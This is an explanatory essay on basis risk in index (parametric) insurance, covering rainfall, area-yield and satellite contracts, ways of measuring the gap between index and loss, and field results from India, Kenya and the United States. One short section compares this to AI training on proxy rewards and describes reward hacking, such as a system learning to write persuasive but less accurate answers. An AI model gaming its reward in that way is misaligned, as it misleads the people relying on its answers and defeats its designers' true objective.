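# Basis risk in index insurance as a case study of proxy-outcome mismatch

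## What is index insurance, and what is basis risk?

Index insurance, also called parametric insurance, pays according to an agreed measurement, such as the rainfall recorded at a weather station, rather than the buyer's own loss. Farmers and herders buy it, mostly against drought, and so do lenders, aid agencies and governments. Ordinary insurance, or indemnity insurance, pays only after the insurer has verified what the buyer lost. Skipping this step makes index insurance cheaper and faster to run, but it also creates basis risk, the risk that the payout differs from the buyer's loss. *Introduction to Weather Index Insurance* (2011), a chapter of a World Bank guide for practitioners, ranks basis risk as the most problematic feature of these contracts.

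### Why ordinary crop insurance is costly for small farms

Index insurance grew out of repeated failures of conventional crop insurance. *New Approaches to Crop Yield Insurance in Developing Countries* (Skees, Hazell and Miranda, 1999) compares the claims and administrative costs of public crop insurance in seven countries with the premiums farmers paid. A scheme that supports itself needs a ratio of costs to premiums below one. The ratio was 2.42 in the United States in the 1980s and 5.74 in the Philippines, and in India the claims alone were about five times the premiums. Governments deliberately subsidised all of these schemes, which partly explains the ratios. But according to Smith and Watts, in *Index Based Agricultural Insurance in Developing Countries*, private firms have never succeeded in selling cover against all causes of crop loss on purely commercial terms, though they do sell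 cover against single, easily recognised perils such as hail.

Part of the cost is loss assessment, which means working out how much of a crop the farmer has lost. Someone who knows a little agronomy has to visit the field, and the insurer also needs some idea of its normal yield. The visit costs about the same for half a hectare as for fifty, but the premium is smaller for a smaller farm. In the late 1980s, Japan's scheme spent 3.57 yen on administration and paid 0.99 yen in claims for every yen of premium. A decade earlier, Brazil's spent 0.28 on administration and paid 4.29 in claims per unit of premium. Skees and his colleagues concluded that an insurer has to spend heavily on monitoring to control its claims.

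The monitoring is mainly meant to limit moral hazard, which arises when insured people take less care to avoid a loss, or report losses that never happened, because someone else will bear the cost. A farmer whose crop is struggling late in the season may make more money by letting it die and filing a claim. Assessors can be corrupt too. In Mexico, before the government closed its agricultural insurer, inspectors commonly took bribes of about 30 percent of the claim.

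Adverse selection occurs earlier, when farmers decide whether to buy insurance. They know their own land better than the insurer does, and those who expect to lose a crop are the most eager to buy. If the insurer charges everyone the average price, safer farmers stay away and the average risk among those insured rises. *Index-based weather insurance for developing countries* (Carter, de Janvry and colleagues, 2014) explains that the insurer cannot solve this by raising the price, because that drives away more of the safer farmers. The paper also cites the expense of signing contracts with thousands of scattered smallholders, and concludes that indemnity insurance does not work for small farms in poor countries.

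### A rainfall contract, worked through

An index contract replaces the visit to the field with a number that neither side controls. The World Bank chapter gives a simple example for drought. Payment begins when rainfall over a set period drops below 100 mm, a level known as the strike or trigger, and reaches its maximum at 50 mm. Suppose that a farmer buys this contract with a sum insured, the most it can pay, of $200, and that the payment rises in a straight line between the two levels. For any rainfall from 50 to 100 mm, then:

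payout = sum insured × (100 − rainfall) ÷ (100 − 50)

The contract pays nothing at 100 mm or more, and $4 for each millimetre below that, up to the full $200 at 50 mm or less. At 70 mm the shortfall is 30 mm, so the farmer receives $120. Indian insurers have sold contracts with this straight-line rule. *Weather Based Crop Insurance in India* (Clarke, Mahul and colleagues, 2012) describes the rule and several variants.

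Nobody has to inspect a crop to settle this contract, so there is no assessment cost and the money can arrive within the season, before the family has sold its plough animals to buy food. Moral hazard also mostly disappears, because the farmer receives $120 at 70 mm whether the crop lives or dies and so still has every reason to save it. *Index Insurance for Climate Risk Management & Poverty Reduction*, a policy paper adapted from a 2007 research report, puts this point at the centre of its case. Everyone in the area buys on the same terms and receives the same payment per unit of cover, so a farmer gains no advantage over the insurer by knowing that their soil is poor.

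An index stops people from profiting by what they alone know about their farm, but buyers can still profit if the insurer misprices an area or a season. The World Bank chapter therefore goes too far in crediting index contracts with "virtually eliminating the adverse selection problem". India's older national scheme paid on the average harvest of an area, which is an index, and charged premiums that did not follow the risk. Between 2000 and 2008, farmers who had to take the cover because they had a crop loan received about 3 rupees in claims for each rupee of premium, while farmers who could choose received 6.4. Clarke and his co-authors attribute the difference to adverse selection, with voluntary buyers taking the cover when it was worth more.

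Suppose the gauge reads 105 mm one year, but the storms miss a nearby farm on the far side of a ridge and its crop is ruined. The contract pays nothing, so the farmer loses both the harvest and the premium. This is a missed loss, meaning a season with a serious loss but no payout. It is also called a false negative or downside basis risk. In another year the gauge reads 70 mm, but a second nearby farm gets two good showers that missed the gauge, and its harvest is normal. Its owner still receives $120. This is an unneeded payout, meaning a payout in a season without a serious loss. It is also called a false positive or upside basis risk. In both years the insurer applied the contract correctly.

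The two errors do not cancel out. The premium has to pay for both kinds of season, and the unneeded $120 goes to a household that has just harvested a crop, while the missing money would have gone to one with nothing. For a cautious buyer, a bad enough index can be worse than no insurance.

Distance from the gauge is the most familiar cause of the mismatch. Tadesse, Shiferaw and Erenstein report in *Weather index insurance for managing drought risk in smallholder agriculture* that designers commonly use one station to represent everything within 20 to 25 km. Even a 20 km radius covers more than 1,200 square kilometres, across which terrain, soil and rainfall can vary. A gauge in the middle of the field would still not eliminate the mismatch, because pests, disease and hail destroy crops even in years of perfect rainfall, and a season's total rainfall can look adequate when all of it fell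 in the first three weeks.

Economists divide a household's loss into two parts. The covariate loss is the average loss across the insured area, and the idiosyncratic loss is the household's departure from that average. An index can track only the covariate loss, and how well a given index does so has to be measured. Carter and his co-authors cite estimates that covariate risk made up 58 percent of the yield risk of smallholders in northern Nigeria and 54 percent in Burkina Faso. If those figures are typical, even an index that tracked the area's losses perfectly would leave farmers with more than two fifths of their yield risk. Neighbours can help one another with some of this remaining risk because they don't all suffer it at once, which is one reason to aim insurance at covariate losses.

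### Kinds of index

Early contracts with small farmers usually used rainfall as the index. The simplest measured total rainfall over the season. India's public insurer sold such a contract in 125 places in 2005, but it soon fell out of favour because long dry spells, which have caused many of the country's large crop losses, may not show up in a total. Other contracts, some already on sale by 2004, split the season into phases with a strike for each, and others counted consecutive dry days. These contracts could also miss losses. Some dry-day contracts treated any rain at all as ending the spell, so 2 mm on the fifteenth day of a month-long drought could cancel the payment without helping the crop.

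An area-yield index is the measured average harvest of a zone. Officials cut and weigh the crop from sample plots, and the contract pays every policyholder in the zone when the average falls below a set share of normal, typically 50 to 90 percent, according to the Index Insurance Forum's *What are the different types of “crop” index insurance?*. Because the index measures the harvest itself, it reflects losses from pests and disease as well as drought, but it requires weighing crops from many plots. Mongolia has used the same idea for livestock, paying herders according to the average losses in their district.

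Satellites can provide an index where gauges are missing, without anyone having to weigh crops. A vegetation index estimates how green the land is from the light that plants absorb and reflect, and insurers were using one for pasture in Spain and North America by 2011. Greenness works reasonably well as a measure for grazing land, where the greenery is the product, but less well for grain, because a satellite may not distinguish one crop from another, or drought from other kinds of stress.

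Some contracts pay on the loss that a model predicts from weather data. In 2006 the World Food Programme, the United Nations food aid agency, spent about $1 million on a policy for Ethiopia that could pay up to $7.1 million. Its index used rainfall at each stage of the growing season to estimate lost crops and income. A modelled loss is still an index, even though it sounds closer to the actual loss than a gauge reading does, and it can be wrong in ways that are harder for a buyer to see.

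Index insurance for hurricanes can be based on the storm's central air pressure as it crosses a defined area, since lower pressure means a stronger storm. The buyers are usually governments. The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, a pool owned by governments in the region, has sold them index cover against hurricanes and earthquakes since 2007.

### From a proposal in 1920 to national schemes

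The idea of index insurance predates most of the data it needs. In 1920 Chakravarti published a detailed plan for insurance across India that would pay when a season's total rainfall fell below a threshold, but nobody carried it out. In the 1940s Harold Halcrow, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, worried that American crop insurance was attracting the worst risks, and compared replacing it with insurance based on area yield or on rainfall and temperature. He preferred area yield for crops and thought weather better suited to grazing land. He also saw that smaller zones would reduce what is now called basis risk. Sweden began area-yield insurance in the early 1950s and India in 1979. Miranda (1991) argued in *Area-Yield Crop Insurance Reconsidered* that it could protect farmers better than policies tailored to each farm, and the United States introduced it in 1993. Skees and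 his co-authors then made the case for index insurance in poor countries, where they imagined standard units of $10 or $100 on sale to anyone in the countryside, including landless labourers and shopkeepers.

India was the first country to try weather index insurance. In 2003 the insurer ICICI Lombard, working with the microfinance institution BASIX and World Bank advisers, sold rainfall insurance to groundnut and castor farmers in one district of Andhra Pradesh. About 1,000 farmers held weather policies that year, and more than 9 million did by 2010–11. Demand explains little of the later growth. The government launched a subsidised weather scheme in 2007, and most of the farmers in it had to join because they had crop loans. Many voluntary pilots in other countries stayed tiny, with 200 farmers in Nicaragua and 400 in Tanzania, according to estimates that Carter and his co-authors collected.

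India's main national scheme bases payouts largely on area yield, with checks on individual farms for hail, flooding and a few other local disasters. By late August, it had insured 24.1 million farmers for the 2026 monsoon season, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana* (2026), a government briefing named after the scheme. A smaller companion scheme, used mostly for fruit, vegetables and plantation crops, still bases payouts on weather readings, which the briefing calls a "proxy" for crop damage.

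### The corresponding terms in AI

People who build AI systems also rely on stand-ins. A reward function scores what a system does, and training changes the system so that it scores higher. The true objective, or true reward, is what the designers want, such as correct and useful answers, but they usually cannot measure it fully. They instead train the system on a proxy reward, a score they can measure, such as ratings from people who read each answer quickly. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward, as when a system learns to write more persuasive but less accurate answers.

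Training an AI system on ratings resembles index insurance because both use a proxy that usually moves with the outcome they are meant to reward or compensate, which is too costly to measure directly. A false answer can get a high rating, much as a crop can die despite a good rainfall reading. One difference is that the AI system changes in response to its score during training, while the insurance contract has no effect on the weather.

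## How is the gap between index and loss measured?

The various causes of basis risk need different remedies, so researchers try to measure them separately as well as together.

### Where the gap comes from

Spatial basis risk is the mismatch caused by the distance between where the index is measured and where the loss occurs. Gao, Yang and Liu (2024), in *Managing Basis Risks in Weather Parametric Insurance*, simulated it with a weather station, an insured property and circular storms. A severe enough storm triggers a payout if it covers the station and causes a loss if it covers the property. If the station and the property are more than one storm diameter apart, no storm can cover both, and the contract misses every loss. A gauge 20 km away may therefore be adequate for a regional drought but useless for a thunderstorm 5 km wide.

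Kriging, a statistical method that estimates rainfall between stations from nearby readings, partly corrects for the distance between a farm and its weather station. But *Kriging Methods for Modelling Spatial Basis Risk in Weather Index Insurances* (2023) distinguishes this spatial problem from structural basis risk, which remains even with a perfect reading at the farm if the payout formula does not match the farmer's loss.

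An index can also miss losses when its dates don't match the crop's growing season. A contract that measures rain from June to September suits a crop sown in early June. If the monsoon comes late and the farmer sows in July, the contract may record enough rain by the end of September, and the crop may still dry out in October. Gao et al. suggest adjusting the dates using satellite images or field records of crop growth.

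Other losses come from perils outside the index. *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection* (Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo, 2016), a World Bank working paper, gives the example of Angela, a maize farmer in northern Ghana. She pays 100 cedi for 1,000 cedi of drought cover and borrows to buy better seed and fertiliser. Locusts damage the crop early in the season, and floods destroy the rest just before harvest. Her drought insurance pays nothing, and she still owes the loan.

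Whether the insurance failed Angela depends on which losses it was meant to cover. Morsink and her co-authors define insured peril basis risk as the mismatch between payouts and losses caused by the peril named in the contract, and production smoothing basis risk as the mismatch between payouts and production losses from any cause. Angela's case counts only under the second definition, because she bought drought cover and there was no drought. An insurer may reasonably take responsibility only for losses from the named peril, but a donor that subsidises the premium to reduce poverty also needs to know about losses from locusts and floods.

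Finally, yields differ even between neighbours. *Risk, Agricultural Production, and Weather Index Insurance in Village India* (2021) uses 11,942 observations of individual parcels of farmland. Seasonal weather explained little of the variation in yields, which came mostly from differences between parcels and from events that the statistical model could not explain. The study suggests that farmers may be right to refuse weather insurance at any positive price. The figures on variation do not establish this, because they include lasting differences in land quality, which add no risk for a farmer who knows about them. Weather must therefore account for a larger share of year-to-year risk than of the total variation in yields.

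### What a better index can remove

Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2014), in *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance*, separate the error in an index from the differences between households. Write L for a household's loss in a season, L̄ for the average loss in its area and I for the index, all in the same units, such as the share of a herd that died. If the contract pays the amount of the index, the household is left with L − I. Adding and subtracting the area average splits this into two parts:

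L − I = (L − L̄) + (L̄ − I)

The term L − L̄ is the household's idiosyncratic loss, and L̄ − I is the error of the index as a measure of the area's average. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, so over many seasons:

Var(L − I) = Var(L̄ − I) + Var(L − L̄) + 2 Cov(L − L̄, L̄ − I)

Var(L̄ − I) is the design risk and Var(L − L̄) is the idiosyncratic risk. The covariance between L̄ − I and L − L̄ is positive for households that tend to do worse than their neighbours in seasons when the index is too low, and negative for those that tend to do better. The covariances sum to zero over all the households in the area, because departures from the average cancel out every season.

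If one household has a design risk of 30, an idiosyncratic risk of 60 and a covariance of 5, which is counted twice, its total basis risk is 100. A perfect index would match the area average in every season, so the design risk and the covariance would both fall to zero. The idiosyncratic risk of 60 would remain, and better satellites, gauges or formulas cannot reduce it. The insurer can reduce it only by redrawing the areas so that the farms in each have more similar losses. Smaller areas usually help, but they need more data, and in a very small area moral hazard and adverse selection can return.

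Stigler and Lobell (2024), in *Optimal index insurance and basis risk decomposition*, use "zonal risk" to mean the part of basis risk that comes from differences within an insured zone. They argue that earlier studies confused the quality of the index with the quality of the zone. In Kenya, neighbouring maize yields differ so much that even the best index could insure only a rather small part of the risk, according to *Optimal Index Insurance and Basis Risk Decomposition*, a summary of their article by the AAEA, the economists' association behind the journal.

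Jensen and his co-authors also give a test of whether full cover reduces a household's variance at all:

Var(L − I) = Var(L) + Var(I) − 2 Cov(L, I)

Index insurance reduces the variance of a household's income only if the variance of the index is less than twice its covariance with the household's losses. A herder whose animals rarely die would not meet this condition, because payouts that arrive in other people's bad seasons would make the herder's steady income more variable.

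Calculating these variances requires several seasons of loss records from individual households. Insurers seldom have them, because they can set the premium from the history of the index alone. In 2014 Jensen and his co-authors could find no study of index insurance in a developing country that had estimated basis risk household by household. Researchers had instead used stand-ins, such as the farmer's distance from the gauge or the share of land planted with the crops the contract was meant for. These studies found that basis risk lowers demand, but distance from a gauge does not measure how much of a loss goes uninsured.

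### Ten seasons and two indices

Even with good records, which of two indices looks better can depend on the measure used. Suppose a farmer earns $100 in a good season and has the following losses and payouts over ten seasons.

| Number of seasons | Loss in each | Index A pays | Index B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| 1 | $60 | $0 | $60 |

Correlation, the traditional measure, is the covariance of loss and payout divided by the product of their standard deviations:

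ρ = Cov(L, I) ÷ (SD(L) × SD(I))

Index A's correlation is 0.65 and index B's is 0.56. A looks better, although it pays nothing in the worst season, because its four accurate payouts outweigh that failure. Morsink and her co-authors object that correlation gives missed losses and unneeded payouts equal weight, even though missed losses harm a poor household far more. Correlation also stays the same if the insurer cuts every payout to a tenth, which would make the cover almost worthless.

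The square of the correlation has a more concrete meaning. A farmer who buys h units of cover faces a variance of

Var(L − hI) = Var(L) − 2h Cov(L, I) + h² Var(I)

The remaining variance, Var(L − hI), is smallest when h = Cov(L, I) ÷ Var(I), where it equals (1 − ρ²) Var(L). This amount of cover therefore removes a share ρ² of the variance in losses, which is 42 percent for index A and 31 percent for index B. With a correlation of 0.3, it would remove only 9 percent.

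These shares are upper limits, because a farmer may buy too much cover or too little. At the payouts in the table, A removes 37 percent of the variance and B removes 26 percent. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (Maier and Scherer, 2025) lists published measures of basis risk, including the share of variance that remains, Var(L − payout) ÷ Var(L), and the average squared difference between loss and payout. Both measures count a windfall as an error in the same way as a shortfall, so Maier and Scherer prefer to weight the two differently.

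Semi-variance counts only large losses. The analyst chooses a threshold K, subtracts it from whatever loss remains after the payout, replaces negative results with zero, and then squares and averages:

semi-variance beyond K = average of max(L − payout − K, 0)²

Jensen and his co-authors set the threshold at the strike of a Kenyan livestock contract, a loss of 15 percent of the herd. In the ten seasons above, with a threshold of $30, the semi-variance is 130 without insurance, 90 with index A and 40 with index B, so B now looks better. But the ranking depends on the threshold. Below $20 it reverses, because the squared excesses over the threshold from B's four uncovered losses of $40 then add up to more than the squared excess from A's single uncovered loss of $60.

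A simpler method is to count the missed losses. Two rates are in use: r, the probability that a season brings a loss without a payout, and the probability of getting no payout once a loss has occurred, which equals r divided by the probability of a loss. The two rates are 10 and 20 percent for index A, and 40 and 80 percent for index B. But if only losses above $50 count as serious, A misses the only one and B misses none. A count also ignores amounts, so a payout of $1 on a loss of $60 would count as a success.

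Some measures let opposite errors cancel out. Gao and his co-authors score an unneeded payout as +1 and a loss that triggers no payout as −1, then average the scores over the years. In their simulation of 100 contracts, the averages for single contracts ranged from −0.20 to 0.20, but the average for the whole portfolio was 0.005. An average so close to zero may reassure an insurer about its total payouts, but it does not help a farmer whose loss triggered no payout.

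Expected utility takes account of the size of each error, how often it happens and what the cover costs. An extra dollar matters more to someone with little money, so economists convert income into utility, which rises more and more slowly as income grows, and average it over the seasons:

expected utility = average of u(income − L + payout − premium)

Suppose that u is the natural logarithm, which represents moderate caution, and that the insurer takes no margin, so each premium equals the average payout, $16 for index A and $6 for index B. Without insurance, the farmer is as well off as with a guaranteed income of $74.4. Full cover from index B raises this figure to $75.3. Full cover from index A, which has the higher correlation, lowers it to $74.1 because the farmer ends the worst season with $24 instead of $40.

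Buying half as much cover from index A would raise the figure to $75.0, so the conclusion depends on how much cover the farmer buys. It also depends on the farmer's other income and risk aversion, which an analyst usually has to assume. Jensen and his co-authors repeated their calculation for three levels of risk aversion.

Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, proposes that insurers report the whole distribution of basis risk as two curves instead of reducing it to one number. One curve gives the chance that the payout falls short of the loss by more than any given amount, and the other gives the chance that it exceeds the loss by more than that amount. In the ten seasons, the chance of a shortfall above $30 is 10 percent with index A and 40 percent with index B. The chance of a shortfall above $50 is still 10 percent with A but zero with B. The curves show this tradeoff, but they don't determine which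 index a buyer should prefer.

They can also reveal shortfalls that don't show up in averages. Because payouts have a maximum and losses may not, a contract can pay as much as farmers lose on average and still pay far less than they lose in the rarest disasters. In Assa's simulation of frost insurance, policyholders gained in bad years that recur within a few decades but lost in more extreme ones.

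### Measuring failure in the worst seasons

Morsink and her co-authors wanted indicators that governments and donors could use without much technical knowledge. They look only at catastrophic losses, which in their example are losses of more than 70 percent of the average yield. Their first indicator, the probability of catastrophic basis risk, is the chance that a farmer with such a loss receives no payout. The catastrophic performance ratio shows how much the farmer gets back for each dollar of premium:

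catastrophic performance ratio = average payout in catastrophic seasons ÷ commercial premium

If losses above $50 count as catastrophic in the ten-season example, index A has a 100 percent probability of catastrophic basis risk and a performance ratio of zero. Index B has a probability of zero and, at a premium of $6, a ratio of 10. These indicators show which index pays in the worst season, but they leave out B's four uncovered losses of $40. The UC Davis policy brief *Measuring Index Insurance Quality* accounts for such losses by calculating both indicators at every yield level and weighting each level by its probability.

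The working paper applies both indicators to 270 Indian weather products, using data from Clarke and his co-authors on payouts and yields from 1999 to 2007. In 148 of the 2,430 cases (270 products over nine years), the yield was 30 percent of its average or less. Farmers would have received nothing or less than the commercial premium in 75 of those 148 cases, so the probability of catastrophic basis risk was 51 percent. Those 75 cases are 3 percent of the total, so r would be 3 percent. Payouts exceeded the premium in 49 percent of the catastrophic cases and 35 percent of the others, so such payouts were only somewhat more likely after a catastrophic harvest.

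A second method gave 33 percent. It fits a curve to all the cases and estimates the chance of a payout when the yield is 30 percent of its average. It also counts any payout as a success, whereas with the 51 percent figure a payout below the premium counts as a failure. Both numbers are defensible, but two products should be compared using figures from the same method.

The performance ratio was 1.01, meaning that farmers in areas that had lost 70 percent of their crop would have received on average $1.01 for each dollar of commercial premium. Insurers more often publish the claims ratio, the share of premiums they pay out over all seasons, but it is a poor guide to payouts in bad seasons. A contract that pays out 80 cents per dollar of premium overall might return $1.10 after a catastrophe, or $6. With a premium multiple of m, a contract whose payouts were unrelated to losses would have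 a performance ratio of 1/m at every level of yield. The Indian products were close to this, since their ratio hardly changed between terrible and excellent harvests. Clarke showed that a cautious farmer should buy nothing if the ratio is below 1 at every level of loss.

Individual farmers probably fared worse than these figures indicate, because the yields are subdistrict averages and leave out differences between neighbours. Morsink and her co-authors therefore treat 1.01 as an upper bound. But the data do not record why crops failed, and some of the 75 failures may have been due to pests or floods in seasons when the index measured the rain correctly. The figures therefore apply to production smoothing basis risk and cannot show how well the products covered drought.

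Both indicators need a lot of data, because catastrophes are rare. A single product that pays once in ten years would need decades of records, and by then farming in the area would have changed, so analysts have to pool many similar products. Farmers' behaviour can also distort the results. If someone takes a paid job, neglects a field and loses the crop, that counts as a loss the index missed. Neither indicator accounts for delay, although a payout that arrives after a family has sold its animals may be worth much less.

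### Rainfall and yields in extreme seasons

Index insurance would be more reliable than an ordinary correlation suggests if rainfall and yields moved together more closely in disasters than in normal seasons. Statisticians call this lower tail dependence and define it as the probability that a yield is in the lowest fraction t of yields, given that rainfall is in its own lowest fraction t, as t approaches zero.

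Basis risk is plausibly smaller in extreme droughts. Ashoka University's *Re-designing crop insurance* explains that an extreme shortage of rain at one gauge usually extends to the surrounding area, while a mild one may be local. Liu and Miranda, in *Tail Dependence among Agricultural Insurance Indices*, found this pattern in the June rainfall of neighbouring counties in Iowa. Gao and his co-authors, by contrast, concluded from their simulation that the severity of an event has no significant effect on basis risk. But their model draws the severity of each storm independently of its size, so it doesn't capture that extreme droughts tend to be widespread.

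To test for tail dependence, researchers use copulas, functions that describe how two quantities move together, apart from how each varies on its own. The Gaussian copula, which is based on the bell curve, has no tail dependence at any correlation below 1. The Clayton copula allows the two quantities to be more closely linked in bad seasons than in good ones. Negi and Ramaswami applied copulas to Indian rainfall and yields in *Basis Risk in Index Insurance* (2018) and a later journal version, which covers nine crops in 311 districts over more than four decades. Of the eight copulas they tried on the pooled data, the Clayton fitted best for every crop.

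The link between drought and crop loss was still weak. Tail dependence was highest for rice, at 0.19, so even the most extreme droughts had only about a one-in-five chance of coinciding with an equally extreme crop loss. For maize, the chance was practically zero.

Bokusheva's *Using copulas for rating weather index insurance contracts* (2018) studies the same question with data from 47 large grain farms in Kazakhstan. It finds that contracts designed around tail dependence may reduce risk significantly more than contracts based on ordinary regression, if the index is a good signal of severe drought. Many local losses average out across the fields of a large farm, so a smallholder might gain less. *Breaking Boundaries*, a working paper, uses tail dependence to draw insurance zones rather than to set payout rules.

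If the index tracks losses most closely in extreme seasons, a contract that pays only in those seasons should give better value. Negi and Ramaswami tested this by simulating 10,000 seasons. One contract paid only when rainfall was more than one standard deviation below its average, and in seasons when yields fell by half it returned over $6 per dollar of premium. A contract that paid for any rainfall below average returned about half as much, because its premium also had to cover payouts in mild seasons. The $6 figure is uncertain, since under their assumptions yields would fall that far in only about four of the 10,000 seasons. But the advantage of insuring only extremes comes from the lower premium as well as from the closer match between index and loss.

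Even so, when Negi and Ramaswami modelled rice farmers in Anantapur and Mahabubnagar, two drought-prone districts, demand disappeared once the premium multiple m rose above about 1.08. They concluded that weather insurance did not appear commercially viable there, although their model assumed that neighbours already shared all their idiosyncratic losses.

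## How large has the gap been in the field?

Most studies lack household loss records, but Jensen and colleagues had them for herders in Marsabit, a dry district of northern Kenya. They revised their 2014 paper and published it as *Index insurance quality and basis risk* (2016).

### Livestock in northern Kenya

Drought caused 47 percent of the livestock deaths that herders in Marsabit reported, more than any other cause, so the district looked like a good place for index insurance. The contract, on sale since January 2010, uses satellite readings of vegetation greenness to predict the share of animals that will die in each division of the district during a half-year season. It pays for predicted losses above a strike of 15 percent, so a predicted death rate of 25 percent pays 10 percent of the insured herd's value.

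The index and the losses are both death rates, so the researchers could subtract one from the other. This is impossible with rainfall and maize harvests, which are measured in different units. The designers had also fitted the index to earlier records of herd losses to minimise basis risk. Few contracts in poor countries use such records, and Jensen and his co-authors considered this one close to a best case.

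Interviewers visited the households every year from 2009 to 2012 and asked about animal births, deaths, sales and purchases. For 736 households over eight seasons, the researchers calculated what share of each herd had died and what full insurance would have paid, whether or not the household had bought any.

The data cover four divisions over eight seasons, or 32 cases. In ten of them, the average herd lost more than 15 percent of its animals. The index triggered no payout in four of those ten, so r is 4/32, or 12.5 percent. It also triggered payouts in eight of the other 22 cases. The chance of a payout was therefore 60 percent when average losses exceeded 15 percent and 36 percent otherwise.

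The researchers also calculated the semi-variance beyond a loss of 15 percent. By that measure, insurance removed an average of 63 percent of the risk from large shared shocks, with a range of 43 to 79 percent across divisions.

In seasons when a household lost more than 15 percent of its herd, it lost 39 percent on average, while the index averaged only 15 percent, the level at which payments begin. The average insured household still bore about 69 percent of its risk from high losses.

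The two results are compatible because large shared shocks made up only 20 percent of the high-loss risk. Most of the rest came from losses that a household's neighbours did not share. These were close to random, with location, herd size, age, savings and a dozen other characteristics together explaining 3 percent of their variation. Smaller insurance areas would have helped somewhat. Shared losses made up 11 percent of the variance in a household's losses with the whole region as one area, 16 percent with separate divisions and 22 percent with the 16 smaller localities in the survey. In some localities the share was above 40 percent, but in others it was so low that even a perfect local index would have covered little.

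Insurance reduced total risk by 31 percent, although removing 63 percent of a fifth of the risk should reduce the total by only about 13 percent. The extra reduction came from payouts in seasons when the division's average loss was below 15 percent. These payouts looked unneeded for the division as a whole, but they reached some households that had lost many animals.

The 31 percent figure probably overstates how well the contract worked. It is the average of each household's percentage reduction in risk, but the average amount of risk fell by only 20 percent, so the households with the most risk got proportionally less protection. The figure also leaves out the premium. After the researchers subtracted the commercial premium from each season's outcome, they found no significant change in the semi-variance beyond 15 percent.

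Full cover at commercial prices also raised the variance of outcomes by 4.7 percent but improved their skewness by 45 percent. A simplified example shows how these results can all be true. Suppose a herder loses 5 percent of the herd in eight seasons out of ten and 40 percent in the other two, once in a regional drought and once from a disease that strikes no other herd. The contract pays 30 percent of the herd's value in the drought and again in one of the good seasons, but nothing after the disease.

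This removes all of the high-loss risk from the shared drought, but half of the herder's total high-loss risk remains. The unneeded payout lifts one good season from 95 to 125 percent of the herd's value, and the variance of the ten outcomes rises by 9 percent. Skewness, which is negative when a few outcomes lie far below the rest, improves from −1.5 to −0.3 because the herder now has one very bad season instead of two, and one unusually good one. A constant premium would not change the variance or the skewness, since it lowers every outcome equally.

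In Marsabit, skewness rose from −1.19 to −0.65. Part of that improvement may have come from windfalls in good seasons, so it does not mean that disasters became 45 percent rarer. In 16 of the 5,888 household seasons, the insured household would have ended below zero after losing nearly all its animals and paying the premium.

The researchers warn that the sample may understate average losses. Of the 924 households in the original survey, 832 stayed for all four rounds, and the researchers then dropped 96 that had no animals for at least one season, because a death rate is undefined for an empty herd. A family whose whole herd died could therefore disappear from the data because of the loss the study was meant to measure. The effect on the 63 and 69 percent figures is harder to predict, because it depends on whether neighbours shared the missing losses. In 2009 the dropped households got only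 8 percent of their income from livestock, compared with 56 percent for those that stayed in the sample, so some of them may simply have been moving out of herding.

### Crops in India and Kenya

The 270 Indian weather products described earlier, which covered 12 crops in 13 districts of one state, also tracked losses poorly. Clarke and colleagues found a correlation ρ of only 0.14 between losses and the payouts these contracts would have made, so even the best amount of cover would have removed only about 2 percent of the variance in losses. For some crops, payouts were lower when yields were lower.

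One study estimated that farmers in a subdistrict with no harvest had a one-in-three chance of receiving nothing. The average payout after a total loss was 12 percent of the sum insured. In subdistricts with twice their normal yield, the average payout was still 6 percent of the sum insured, and farmers had a 45 percent chance of receiving some payout.

The yield records may exaggerate the missed losses. They came from sample harvests that also determined payouts under India's older area-yield scheme, and some officials may have reported low yields to trigger claims. In those cases, the weather index would seem to have missed a loss that never happened. Nobody had a similar reason to report falsely high yields, so the evidence of payouts after good harvests is more reliable. Governments and companies have since added many weather stations, which may have reduced basis risk.

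*Risk, Agricultural Production, and Weather Index Insurance in Village India* estimates how much of the variation in yields any weather index could explain, rather than testing an actual contract. It uses data from 1,079 households in 30 villages over ten cropping seasons from 2009 to 2013. Seasonal weather accounted for 19 to 20 percent of that variation. Weather's share rises to about a third when differences between parcels and between villages, which are mostly lasting, are left out.

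Even a third may be too high an estimate for rainfall insurance, because the statistical model attributes to weather everything that affected a whole village in one season, including any widespread pest. But the data contain only one major drought, in 2009, so they may understate how much weather matters over a longer period.

Stigler and Lobell covered far more fields but fewer years. They used satellite estimates of maize yields from 2016 to 2019 at 159,600 points in 798 Kenyan wards. The wards, the country's smallest administrative areas, average 97 square kilometres. On average, the best possible index for each ward explained 52 percent of the variance in yields, and the ward's average yield explained 51 percent. Simple indices of rainfall, temperature, soil moisture and greenness each explained about 11 percent.

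In Kenya, a single ideal index for the whole country would have explained 41 percent of the variance in maize yields, and separate indices for 798 wards would have explained only 52 percent. In the United States, an ideal index for each county explains about 75 percent, although the average county is 17 times the size of a Kenyan ward.

Four years is a short record for such calculations. Over four seasons, an index unrelated to yields would explain about a third of the variance on average, and the best index would explain at least that much even if yields were random. The 52 percent is therefore probably too high, while the 11 percent is puzzlingly low, so the two figures may not be on the same scale. Stigler and Lobell caution that better-designed weather indices would probably outperform the seasonal averages they used.

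### Pasture in the United States

The United States has a much larger programme, which insures pasture, rangeland and hay against low rainfall. It has paid out almost $9 billion, according to Virginia Tech's *New research shows how farmers can be left dry by rainfall insurance* (2025), and covered nearly 290 million acres in 2023. Ranchers split their cover between at least two periods of two months. The programme pays separately for each period in which rainfall in the ranch's grid cell falls below a chosen level, from 70 to 90 percent of its historical average. A rancher who loses forage can therefore receive no payment (a complete miss) or a payment for only one period (a partial miss).

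In *Quantifying Basis Risk in Rainfall Index Insurance*, Belgacem and Parsons (2025) compared the official rainfall index with forage growth in 176 grid cells in western and central Nebraska from 1988 to 2023. They estimated forage growth from satellite images and a model of plant production. When forage fell short, the chance of a complete miss was 12 percent and the chance of a partial miss was 44 percent. Even for the best pairs of months, the average correlation between rainfall and forage was only 0.45.

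The 12 percent may be too low. The paper also gives the chance of a complete miss for each pair of months and level of cover, pooled across all the cells. Those figures average about 19 percent and range from 6 to 44 percent, so the risk depends heavily on which months and level of cover a rancher chooses.

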